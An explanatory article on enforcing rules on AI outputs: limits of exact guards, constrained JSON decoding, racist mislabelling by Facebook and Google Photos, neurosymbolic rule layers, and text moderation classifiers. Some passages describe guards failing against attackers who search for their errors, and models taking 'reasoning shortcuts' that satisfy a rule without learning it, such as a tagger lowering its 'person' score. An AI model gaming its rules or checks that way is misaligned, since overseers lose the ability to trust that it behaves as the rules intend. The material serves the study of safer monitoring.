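For some rules, a monitor has no advantage over a guard. If a rule forbids sending a customer a false statement, the monitor must determine whether the text is false before allowing it to be sent. When the set of forbidden texts is undecidable, no exact monitor exists. The same difficulty arises when a program performs an ordinary operation, such as writing a file, and the harm lies in what the file contains. A monitor could still intervene later if the file leads to a further action that it can recognize and stop.

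### How much the theorem rules out

Real language models have a maximum output length, so they are not full generators and have only finitely many possible outputs. Every finite policy is decidable, because a program can contain a complete list of the forbidden texts. An exact guard therefore exists, in principle, for any real model and any definite policy.

A list of verdicts for every possible output would be impractically long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible outputs of full length. A much shorter program might give the same verdicts, but someone would have to find it. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no single method can construct the exact guard for every length limit. They note that this doesn't show that the guard for a particular limit is unavailable or needs a lot of computation. In *On the Impossibility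 of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) present cryptographic results which suggest that efficient filters may not exist even where exact ones do.

The theorem also sets no minimum on a guard's average error, because it counts strings without weighting them by how often they occur. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite list of outputs accounts for 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard that passes the permitted outputs on this list and blocks everything else is sound. It may wrongly block infinitely many strings, but they make up fewer than one in a thousand of the outputs the model produces. Somebody still has to classify the outputs on the list correctly, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do this for every possible list.

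A guard's average error rate is a poor measure of risk when attackers are searching for its errors. Suppose a fraction α of uses are attacks, each attack gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each such output causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. If one use in a thousand is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds and each success causes a loss of a million dollars, the expected loss is at least 100 dollars per use, however rarely the guard errs with other users. The same bound applies to decidable policies if the guard isn't sound.

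Amer and colleagues describe their contribution as a characterization and acknowledge that several of the individual results are close to known ones. Glukhov and others had already applied Rice's theorem to censoring model outputs, and Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider proved a similar equivalence for program analysis in 2006. The preprint is version 0.1, and its authors used AI tools in preparing it. This matters less than usual for the central theorem, since a reader can check the proof in a few minutes.

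Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about meaning or effect should state the error rate it tolerates for a specified kind of use and adversary. The theorem supports this by showing that some errors are unavoidable, but it doesn't determine which errors people should accept. They also warn that wrongly blocking an output could cause harm, because the output might have contained a warning or a remedy. They do not claim that any particular filter has caused such harm.

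### Masking illegal tokens

Developers commonly enforce rules about form by building them into generation, so that the model never produces a forbidden text. This approach works for such rules, but it doesn't avoid the guard's difficulty in general. For example, a generator that produces only true sentences of arithmetic necessarily misses infinitely many true ones.

Exact enforcement is mainly used to make models produce text that other programs can read. Much of this text is in JSON, a format that stores data in named fields, and a JSON schema defines which fields and values are legal. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, constrained decoding, in which a program called an engine intervenes before the model generates each token.

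1. The engine updates its record of where the text stands in the grammar, for example inside a quotation or just after a comma.
2. It works out which tokens could come next in a text that can still end legally.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities, and the engine sets those of all other tokens to zero. This is the mask.
4. The engine rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, draws a token and starts again. The marker that ends the text becomes available only when the text is complete.

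Unlike an instruction in the prompt, the mask makes an illegal token impossible. If the engine works correctly, every finished text is legal, although a length limit can cut a text off before it is finished.

The second step is hard because a model's tokens don't match the units of the grammar. One token may contain the end of a word, a quotation mark and a comma, while a keyword may take several tokens. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports that existing methods needed tens of minutes to prepare for common grammars. The paper's method does this 17.71 times faster.

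### How masking changes the model's choices

The mask guarantees a legal text, but it can make the model produce one that it would otherwise rarely have produced. Suppose a model starts its answer with A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1. Only 1% of its continuations after A are legal, while all of its continuations after B are. The mask removes neither A nor B, because both can begin a legal text, so the model still starts with A 90% of the time.

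| First token | Model's probability | Legal share of continuations | Product | Share of the model's legal texts | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 8% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 92% | 10% |

If the model wrote freely and someone discarded the illegal texts, only about 8% (0.009 / 0.109) of the remaining texts would start with A. With masking, the model chooses A first and is then limited to the few legal continuations.

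*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes the distortion as building up over the whole text. At each step, the model gives legal tokens a total probability α. Rescaling divides the chosen token's probability by α, so masking divides the probability of a complete text by the product of its α values. If the illegal continuations after A all fail at the next token, α is 0.01 there, and masking makes legal texts that start with A a hundred times more likely, while texts that start with B keep their original probability.

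Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on Mixtral, an open language model, in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1. Under this grammar, the model produced a string ending in 1 only 30% of the time. It often began with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000, which violates the user's instruction.

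### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues define the goal, grammar-aligned decoding, as producing only legal texts while keeping their relative probabilities as the model had them. The exact formula multiplies the model's probability for each token by c, the probability that a text continuing freely from that token will turn out legal:

Q(token) = P(token) × c(token) / sum of P × c over all tokens

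In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, which gives the 8%. Ordinary masking amounts to replacing c with 1 whenever it is above zero. Nobody can compute c exactly in general, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards illegal texts. In the example it takes about nine attempts on average, but with stricter grammars almost every attempt can fail. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model for test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 were legal. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) reduce the waste by ruling out beginnings that have already proved illegal.

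Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts out as ordinary masking and learns from each text it generates. Whenever the mask removes tokens, the program records how much probability they had and lowers its estimate of c for the path that led there. The estimates converge to the true values with enough samples, but on some problems the match with the model's own distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

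The effect on the quality of answers was also uneven. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct solutions in 2,000 attempts, while masking produced 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 and masking produced 363. Overall, the two methods solved nearly the same set of problems. Sampling faithfully from the model's distribution helps when the model already tends towards the right answer, but it doesn't add answers the model couldn't otherwise produce.

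Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a legal text instead and revise it repeatedly. Their program cuts the text at a random point, generates a new ending with masking, and decides at random whether to keep the new version. The chance of keeping it depends on how probable the old and new versions are, both under the model and under masking. If the program regenerates whole texts in the A and B example, it accepts every proposed change from A to B but only one in a hundred from B to A. In the long run, this brings the share of A down to the correct 8%. Every intermediate version is legal, so the program can stop at any time.

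In a newer approach, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (*The Parser Already Knows*, 2026) train a small model in advance to estimate c, using 1,000 unconstrained texts drawn for each grammar. The model's inputs are the candidate token and the engine's record of its place in the grammar. The correction only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so the text is still guaranteed to be legal.

They tested this on 14 grammars for small formulas. Ordinary masking took 2.97 seconds per text on average, ASAp took 16.62 seconds, and the simpler version of their correction took 2.52 seconds. On 12 of the 14 grammars, the correction also came closer than masking to the model's own distribution over legal texts. With a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes for a single text, while the correction took three to four seconds. The accuracy comparison puts ASAp at a disadvantage because they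 limited it to 100 samples per grammar to save computation, but users would face similar limits in practice.

### Speed, coverage and accuracy

Geng and colleagues tested six engines on nearly 10,000 JSON schemas, most of them from real software, and found that a mask can make generation faster. On schemas for function calls, an open-source engine called Guidance took 6.37 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.40 without constraints, because it skips the model wherever only one continuation is legal. Two other engines, llama.cpp and Outlines, took about 30 milliseconds.

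The engines differed more in how many schemas they could handle. The table shows the share of schemas for which each engine produced legal output in tests published in January 2025.

| Engine | Function calls | Easier schemas from GitHub | Harder schemas from GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
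| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others, because those companies' engines run on their own models. Their scores are low mostly because they rejected many schemas. OpenAI's engine accepted only 9% of the harder schemas, but every output for those was legal. XGrammar accepted 69% of the harder schemas and produced a legal output for 41% of the ones it accepted. Outlines often timed out.

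An engine can misinterpret a schema by forbidding legal texts or allowing illegal ones, errors that correspond to the guard's wrong blocks and wrong approvals. In an official test suite that covers 45 groups of schema features, XGrammar allowed at least one illegal text in 38 groups, and Guidance did so in one. A grammar is decidable, so an exact engine is possible in theory, but in practice "guaranteed" output depends on how well the engine is programmed.

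Researchers disagree about whether constraints make answers worse. Geng and colleagues found small gains with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% without constraints to between 81.6% and 83.8% with them. The format included a field for the model's reasoning before the answer, which may matter because some earlier studies had found losses. A critic had blamed those losses on poor prompts and badly designed schemas.

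Other measurements vary widely from model to model. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), one model went from 0% accuracy with plain JSON to 75% with constraints, while the much larger Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that a small model benefits more than a bigger one if the constraint suits the task. A mask can repair the format errors that weak models often make, but strong models usually get the format right without it, so they benefit less and the distortion can still make their answers worse.

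### Legal form and false content

Counting legal outputs can miss such losses. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) therefore measures validity and correctness separately, and *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) finds that errors of meaning remain after constraints remove errors of form. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" where the schema allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model continues with another zero and ends up with 890000, which is legal but ten times too large.

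Harmful content can pass in the same way. If a schema has a field for a message to the customer, that field usually accepts any string, including an insult.

A grammar can contain the airline's refund rule. Suppose each decision has a field "cancelled", which is true or false, and a field "refund", which must be 0 unless "cancelled" is true. A mask can enforce this exactly. But if the refund comes first and the model writes 300, the mask forces the model to write "true" for "cancelled", even if the model gave "false" a probability of 95%. Putting "cancelled" first avoids this problem, but the model will still fill in that field from what the customer wrote in her email.

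## Offensive labels on photos and videos

Programs that label photos and videos have to ground words in pixels or sound, and some of their mistakes are serious insults.

### Facebook's "Primates" prompt

In September 2021, Facebook automatically asked users who had watched a video featuring Black men if they would like to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The video, posted by the British tabloid the Daily Mail on 27 June 2020, had nothing to do with apes or monkeys. According to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'*, it shows a white man allegedly calling the police about a group of Black men, then cuts to unrelated footage of officers arresting a Black tenant at his own home.

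Darci Groves, a former content design manager at Facebook, publicized a screenshot that a friend had sent her. According to The New York Times' *Facebook Apologizes After A.I. Puts 'Primates' Label on Video of Black Men* (2021), the company apologized for "an unacceptable error", and a product manager wrote that it was looking into the root cause. Facebook also said, in a statement quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Facebook mistakenly labels black men 'primates'*, that it had disabled "the entire topic recommendation feature" while it investigated.

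Facebook does not appear to have published a cause since then. The prompt was a topic recommendation, in which Facebook sometimes asked viewers whether they wanted more posts from a related category. The wrong topic could have come from the images, the text around the video or the habits of the people who watched it. In any case, a program chose the topic and sent the question to users without an adequate check.

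Checking whether the label was true might not have helped, because humans are primates in the zoological sense. But in everyday speech "primate" usually refers to apes and monkeys, and racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries. The label was insulting because of what it implied, and truth conditions don't cover implied meaning.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google had a similar failure in 2015. A couple of months after it released its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former Google employees say this happened because the training data contained too few photos of Black people and too few employees tried the feature before its release.

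Google apologized and promised longer-term fixes. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test of the app on 40,000 images that included many animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the 2015 incident and was also blocking the other three words.

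The block applied to particular words, so searches for "baboon", "gibbon" and "orangutan" still worked. Users could also find capuchin monkeys if they left out the word "monkey". In a separate test with more than 10,000 photos of people, a search for "African american" returned a single picture of grazing antelope, a mistake that blocking the names of apes does not prevent.

The New York Times ran a smaller test in 2023 with 44 images. Google Photos found cats, kangaroos and most other animals, but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and by then no baboons or orangutans either. Apple's app gave similar results, though it found a picture of Gorilla Tape from the text on the packaging. Both apps recognized lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans. Amazon's app returned various primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals.

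No controlled test seems to have been published since then, and the product has changed. Google Photos now accepts searches in everyday language and offers Ask Photos, a search mode that runs on Google's Gemini models. Users can switch between this mode and the classic search, according to *Google Photos can finally remember how much you don't want to use* (Android Authority, 2026). *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints about inaccurate results, so a failed search for a gorilla in Ask Photos would not by itself show that the block is still there.

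### Offensive words in children's captions

Speech recognition programs can also introduce an insult when they transcribe a word incorrectly. In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) collected 7,013 videos from 24 children's channels on YouTube. For each video, they examined YouTube's own automatic captions and a second automatic transcript they made with Amazon Transcribe, a commercial service.

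Compiling a list of words unsuitable for children was one of the harder parts of the project. The researchers merged a public list of over 1,300 offensive words with 76 taboo words that children had used in a field study. They then removed words for nationalities and religions, and words that appeared at least five times in the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films rated suitable for all ages. The final list had 1,301 entries, but some were still harmless in context. "Ho", for example, is a slur, but it is also what Santa Claus says. The researchers therefore picked 16 words that are offensive in any children's video.

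Nearly one in ten videos had at least one of these 16 words in one transcript or the other. But this is a poor measure of what children saw on YouTube. The study's channel counts add up to 57 for YouTube's captions and 813 for Amazon's transcripts. If these are counts of videos, the rates are 0.8% and 11.6%. The YouTube Kids app also had most English subtitles switched off, although the same videos showed them on the main site.

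Two people listened to 100 passages whose transcripts contained one of five highly offensive words, and none of the words was in the audio. In other examples, the transcription programs turned "crab" into "crap" and "brave" into "rape". Amazon's program also gives each word a confidence score, and many of the offensive words had high scores, so hiding low-scoring words would not have removed them.

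Ramesh and colleagues tried to repair the transcripts by blanking out the offensive word and using a language model to choose a replacement from similar words. The best model restored the right word in 28% of YouTube's errors and 25% of Amazon's, in a sample limited to passages that needed only one word changed. Its first choice was a taboo word in roughly one case in six. Another model picked "porn" over "corn" to complete "I love ...".

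### How a tagger chooses a label

The companies' systems differ in their details, but a basic photo tagger works in four steps.

1. The program reads the photo as a grid of pixels, usually with three numbers for the red, green and blue in each.
2. A neural network turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1 for every label on a fixed list.
3. The program compares each score with a threshold, such as 0.5, and keeps the labels that exceed it.
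4. The app displays these labels or uses them to answer searches.

"Gorilla" and "bicycle" are two labels on the network's list. The network learns how to score them from labelled photos, and a common training method penalizes a wrong label with score s by −ln(1 − s). If the network gives a photo of a man a score of 0.9 for either label, the penalty is about 2.3. Training therefore pushes both scores down equally hard, although most people would find it funny to label him a bicycle and appalling to label him a gorilla.

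Developers can multiply the penalty for chosen mistakes, say by 10,000, but this helps only if the network makes those mistakes during training. When a collection contains few photos of Black people, the network may rarely or never mislabel them as apes during training, so the heavier penalty may rarely or never apply. More varied photos therefore matter as much as heavier penalties. Google told The New York Times that it had since diversified its image collections.

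### When a label is worth showing

Developers can also take the costs into account at the moment of display. Suppose a correct "gorilla" label gains the user 1 unit of convenience and a wrong one does 10,000 units of harm. If the label is correct with probability p, showing it is worthwhile on average only if:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10,000

This gives p > 10,000 / 10,001, or just over 0.9999. A wrong "bicycle" label might do no more harm than a correct one does good, in which case the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.5. A single threshold for all labels would therefore be either far too strict for "bicycle" or far too lax for "gorilla".

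The figure of 10,000 is invented, and nobody knows how to measure it. It also covers every mistake with the label, although calling a chimpanzee a gorilla insults nobody. A better rule would apply the figure only to mislabelled people, so the program could be fairly unsure about the species if it were almost certain that the subject wasn't human. For example, if a photo shows a gorilla with probability 0.95 and most of the remaining probability is for a chimpanzee, the label is worth showing as long as the probability that the photo shows a person is below about 1 in 10,500.

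Amazon's high-confidence mistakes with children's speech show that a score of 0.9999 is not necessarily a 0.9999 probability of being right, so the developer has to test how often labels with such scores are wrong. If the true error rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 30,000. The developer therefore needs about that many trials without an error to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

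The trials also have to resemble the cases that matter. A test on thirty thousand landscape photos would not measure how often the tagger gives people offensive labels, and an average over all people can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the test photos, and the tagger gives an offensive label to 1 in 200 of its members and to nobody else. The overall error rate is then 1 in 10,000.

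Even this rate might be too high for a popular product. Google says nearly half a billion people use the search in Photos every month. If each of them faced the risk once a month, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce nearly 50,000 insults a month. Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that with billions of users, even an error that affects one person in a billion will surface.

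### A rule against animal labels

The rule "no person gets an animal label" looks easier to guarantee than an error rate. With x standing for anything that appears in a photo, one can write it as:

Person(x) → ¬AnimalLabel(x)

The sign ¬ means "not". AnimalLabel(x) is easy to ground, because the program can look up which labels it is about to display. Person(x) is harder, because the program has only the output of a detector, which is either another neural network or another score from the network that labels the photo. The table shows what can happen when the photo contains a person.

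| Detector's verdict | Label chosen | Rule, as computed | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | None | Satisfied | No label |
| Person | Gorilla | Violated | No label, because the program removes it |
| No person | Gorilla | Satisfied | The insult |

In the last row, the detector has missed the person, so Person(x) is false and the rule is satisfied. The translation is acceptable and the enforcement works correctly, but the system still outputs the insult because the grounding failed.

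A good detector would make these insults rare if its mistakes were independent of the tagger's. Suppose the tagger gives an animal label to 1 in 10,000 people and the detector misses 1 person in 100. If the mistakes were independent, 1 in a million people would end up with an animal label. But the detector may well miss the same people the tagger mislabels, especially if both learned from the same unbalanced collection of photos. If it misses half of them, 1 in 20,000 people still end up with an animal label, and the rule has prevented only half of the insults.

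A former Google employee told The New York Times that the company's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. The employee said Google fixed the problem before customers had access to the product. A rule that begins with "if this is a person" would not have protected anyone the camera did not recognize as a person.

The rule could instead allow an animal label only when the program has established that the subject is not a person. Failing to detect a person would then no longer let an offensive label through by default. But the program needs a way to establish that the subject is not a person, and showing that this method is reliable takes the same 30,000 trials as before.

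The words in a rule also need careful definitions. If Person(x) refers to the photo as a whole, a family picture in front of the gorilla enclosure loses the correct label "gorilla". If a developer copies the label hierarchy from zoology, it will contain the rule Person(x) → Primate(x), and a program that enforces this rule will add "primate" to every photo of a person.

### Logical rules for driving videos

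Researchers have tested how well neural networks follow rules of this kind, but on traffic scenes rather than offensive labels. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) provides 243 logical rules for a collection of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Boxes in the videos mark road users and traffic lights, and each box has some of 41 labels that describe what the object is, what it is doing and where it is.

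Most of the rules forbid a pair of labels on the same box. A traffic light, for example, cannot be both red and green. Others require that something crossing the road be a pedestrian or cyclist, or that every box contain at least one road user or traffic light. Together, the rules reduce the possible combinations of labels from about 2.2 trillion to just under five million.

Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that held for every box in the human-made annotations. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real pedestrians don't always do so. They also had to drop the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, because some annotations wrongly marked objects as doing both.

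They then trained six detectors on the videos without showing them the rules. At every threshold tested, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule. This was probably less serious than it sounds. A prediction with no labels breaks two of the rules, and most predictions broke about two, so many violations may have been omissions rather than contradictions. Still, all six detectors sometimes reported a light that was red and green at once. More accurate detectors did not reliably produce fewer violations.

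One remedy was to add a penalty for broken rules during training. Logical formulas are either true or false, but training needs a quantity that changes gradually, so the researchers used fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth. In one version, if a light scores 0.9 for red and 0.8 for green, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and lowering either score reduces it. The penalty often improved accuracy, but it never reduced the number of rule-breaking predictions by much.

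The other remedy was to correct the finished predictions. A solver took at most a few milliseconds to find the smallest change that satisfied all 243 rules. This guarantees compliance, but it made every detector slightly less accurate. The researchers then set a higher penalty for changing labels that the detector usually gets right, and in the best version also for changing labels it had scored decisively. With these penalties, the correction did not reduce accuracy.

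The table gives the results for the detector that did best overall. Accuracy here is a standard measure for video detection, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Accuracy | Always obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.78 | No |
| Penalty in training | 31.78 | No |
| Fewest corrections | 30.56 | Yes |
| Weighted corrections | 30.78 | Yes |
| Penalty and weighted corrections | 31.81 | Yes |

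The gains are small, and with the other two kinds of fuzzy logic, the penalty made this detector worse. The table also shows each method at its best setting. Compliance rose much more, from under 10% of predictions to all of them.

### Consistent answers and correct ones

Later work has made this kind of enforcement easier to use. In *PiShield*, Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024) released a software package that builds such rules into a network and guarantees compliance for any input. Its applications include driving. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) addresses the slowness of earlier guaranteed layers on large tasks. It adds a layer after the network that changes the scores just enough for an allowed answer to score highest. If a rule says that a shape must be yellow and the network gives yellow 0.3 and another colour 0.5, the layer changes the scores to about 0.405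 and 0.395.

In a test of finding paths across maps of 30 by 30 squares, the layer always produced a valid path. Approximate methods did so less than 7% of the time, and the older exact methods ran out of time. The layer also guarantees that Sudoku boards follow the rules, and 66% of its boards were correct. The guarantee covers only the rules, so the other third followed them but were still the wrong solution.

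Enforcing a rule can delete the correct label and keep the offensive one. Suppose a tagger scores a box containing a person 0.9 for "gorilla" and 0.6 for "person", and a rule forbids the two labels together. If both labels are equally reliable, the weighted correction in *ROAD-R* deletes "person", because deleting the lower-scored label carries a smaller penalty. The output then satisfies the rule, but the app displays "gorilla". The layer by Konathala and colleagues settles labels in an order the user chooses, so it also keeps "gorilla" if "gorilla" comes before "person".

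The formula can't prevent this, because "no person gets an animal label" and "nothing with an animal label is a person" are logically equivalent. The developer has to add an instruction, separate from the rule, to always delete the animal label in a conflict. That instruction works only if the program detects the conflict. At a threshold of 0.7, it would already have discarded "person", so there would be no conflict to detect.

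Training on rules has a related weakness. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case in which a system grounds concepts wrongly but still gives accurate answers that comply with the rules. A car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights can confuse the two and still stop every time. The confusion becomes dangerous when another rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that satisfy a rule trivially, without learning the concepts in it, especially when the rule provides most of the supervision. A tagger penalized for labeling the same photo "person" and "gorilla" could learn to lower its "person" score on difficult photos, which would reduce rule violations without making it any less likely to label people as gorillas.

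### What removing a label achieves

Google's block avoids all of these problems because it doesn't depend on recognizing a person. If the app can't display the word "gorilla", it can't label any photo with it, whatever the network computes. As with other word bans, a program can enforce this exactly. Of the remedies here, only removing the word guarantees that users won't see it as a label even when the detector fails.

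The guarantee covers only the words on the list. In 2018, the app could still have labelled a person as a baboon or an orangutan. By 2023, searches for these animals failed too, which suggests that Google had extended the block. Facebook's prompt used "Primates", a word that would not appear on a list of individual species. Facebook switched off all topic recommendations, which also blocked offensive labels nobody had thought of, but users lost the harmless recommendations too.

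Removing a label also leaves the network unchanged. The same confusion can reappear in another product, as it did in the Nest camera, or in another form, such as a poor selection of photos in an album. Users can't tell whether the underlying technology has improved, because the app never shows which label the network would choose. In the 2023 test, Google Lens, which searches the web with a photo, did not name a gorilla but showed pictures of other gorillas as visual matches. That suggests the software recognized the animal but did not display its name.

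Most people lose little without these labels. They can't search for their photos of the ape house, and an iPhone user complained to Apple about this in 2019. Someone who studies primates would lose much more. A Google spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Mitchell agreed with removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". Both are applying the inequality for errors that do unequal harm, but without numbers. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, suspected that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people, but that they feared for their reputations if they were wrong.

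Removing an offensive label seems reasonable for a photo album, where a missing label does little damage. It would be a poor choice for a car, which needs the label "pedestrian" even though it is sometimes wrong. For captions, it depends on the word. Blanking out the 16 worst words in children's videos would do almost no harm, but the longer list of 1,301 includes "gay" and "queer", and Ramesh and colleagues call for experts to revise it.

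Removing labels also works best when the list of labels is fixed. Users who can search in everyday language can ask for "the big hairy animals from our trip" without using any blocked word, and a photo of a person in the results would be just as insulting as before.

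## Text filters and their errors

A text filter blocks a message or lets it pass. Platforms run filters on users' posts, and AI companies run them on requests to a chatbot and on its replies. A text filter starts with an advantage over a photo tagger, because a rule against insults is about words and the filter receives those words directly. But the words alone often aren't enough to tell whether a message is an insult.

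### Word lists

The simplest filter blocks any message that contains an entry from a list of banned words. A program can enforce this rule exactly, as it can other rules about form. The errors come from translating a ban on insults into a ban on listed words, because some insults contain no listed words and some harmless messages do.

Some of these errors are easy to fix. A program that searches for the letters "ass" also blocks "class" and "assistant", but checking whole words avoids this. Errors involving quotation are harder to fix. A filter that bans the word "idiot" blocks not only insults but also complaints about them, such as "Your agent called me an idiot". *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of tests for hate-speech filters in ten languages, includes messages that quote or mention hateful remarks to oppose them.

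Some groups have also reclaimed slurs that others use against them, and their members use these words among themselves to express pride or friendship. The same word can be an insult or a greeting, depending on who writes it and to whom, but a word list contains no information about the writer or the recipient.

A word list also lets through every insult made of ordinary words. The benchmark in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) includes a test sentence stating that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The sentence contains no slur, and banning any of its words would block many harmless messages.

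### Classifiers trained on examples

A trained classifier scores messages, and the filter blocks those that score above a threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers traditionally build such a classifier by collecting thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart without ever receiving the policy itself. Nobody writes the policy as a formula either, so translation and grounding merge into a single statistical guess.

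This makes disagreement among the annotators part of the rule. Suppose 60% of all annotators would call a certain joke an insult. If the developer trains on individual votes with the usual penalty, the average penalty for a score s is:

−0.6 ln s − 0.4 ln(1 − s)

This is smallest at s = 0.6, so the ideal score is the share of annotators who object. A developer can instead train on the majority vote of a few annotators. A random panel of five would call the joke an insult 68% of the time, and two such panels would disagree 43% of the time. The classifier then learns a firm yes or no that depends heavily on which five people labelled the joke.

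Annotators also differ in systematic ways. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a research review, describes a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English.

According to the same review, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect, which suggests that part of the bias came from the labelling. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

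Those classifiers are now old, but dialect bias has also been found in newer systems. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American Language than for texts in White Mainstream English, and they often favoured the latter.

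A single accuracy figure can hide such weaknesses, especially if the test data have the same gaps as the training data. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced 29 tests of what a hate-speech classifier should be able to do, based on earlier research and interviews with people from civil society. The tests revealed critical weaknesses in some of the best research models of the time and in two commercial products. The multilingual version left out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalents.

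Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether newer systems could recognize reclaimed slurs. Eight language models and moderation systems classified the slurs in 300 posts as reclaimed or derogatory. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the community concerned had judged it. The systems' agreement with the majority verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero.

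About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the systems' instructions. WildGuard, a classifier designed mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Most of these models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. The annotators were also told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but a filter on a real platform usually lacks this information.

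### Language models that read a policy

A newer kind of filter takes two inputs, the message and a policy in plain English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons in writing about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. Developers can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining a classifier, and anyone with access to the policy can see which rule the filter is supposed to apply. Meanwhile, older classifiers are disappearing. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

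The policy remains in English, so the model has to interpret it for every message, which leaves as much room for disagreement as the principles in a constitution do. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) points out that a prompt also has to convey every nuance of the policy by itself, whereas individual misunderstandings tend to average out over thousands of labelled examples.

OpenAI's own tests give a mixed picture of accuracy. They use the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really break the rule, with recall, the share of violations that the filter flags:

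F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model reached an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation dataset from 2022. When it had to apply several policies at once, it got all of them right for only 46.3% of inputs. On the same measure, GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2% and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool, scored 52.2%. Getting every policy right is a strict standard, since a model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would, if its errors were independent, get all ten right less than half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

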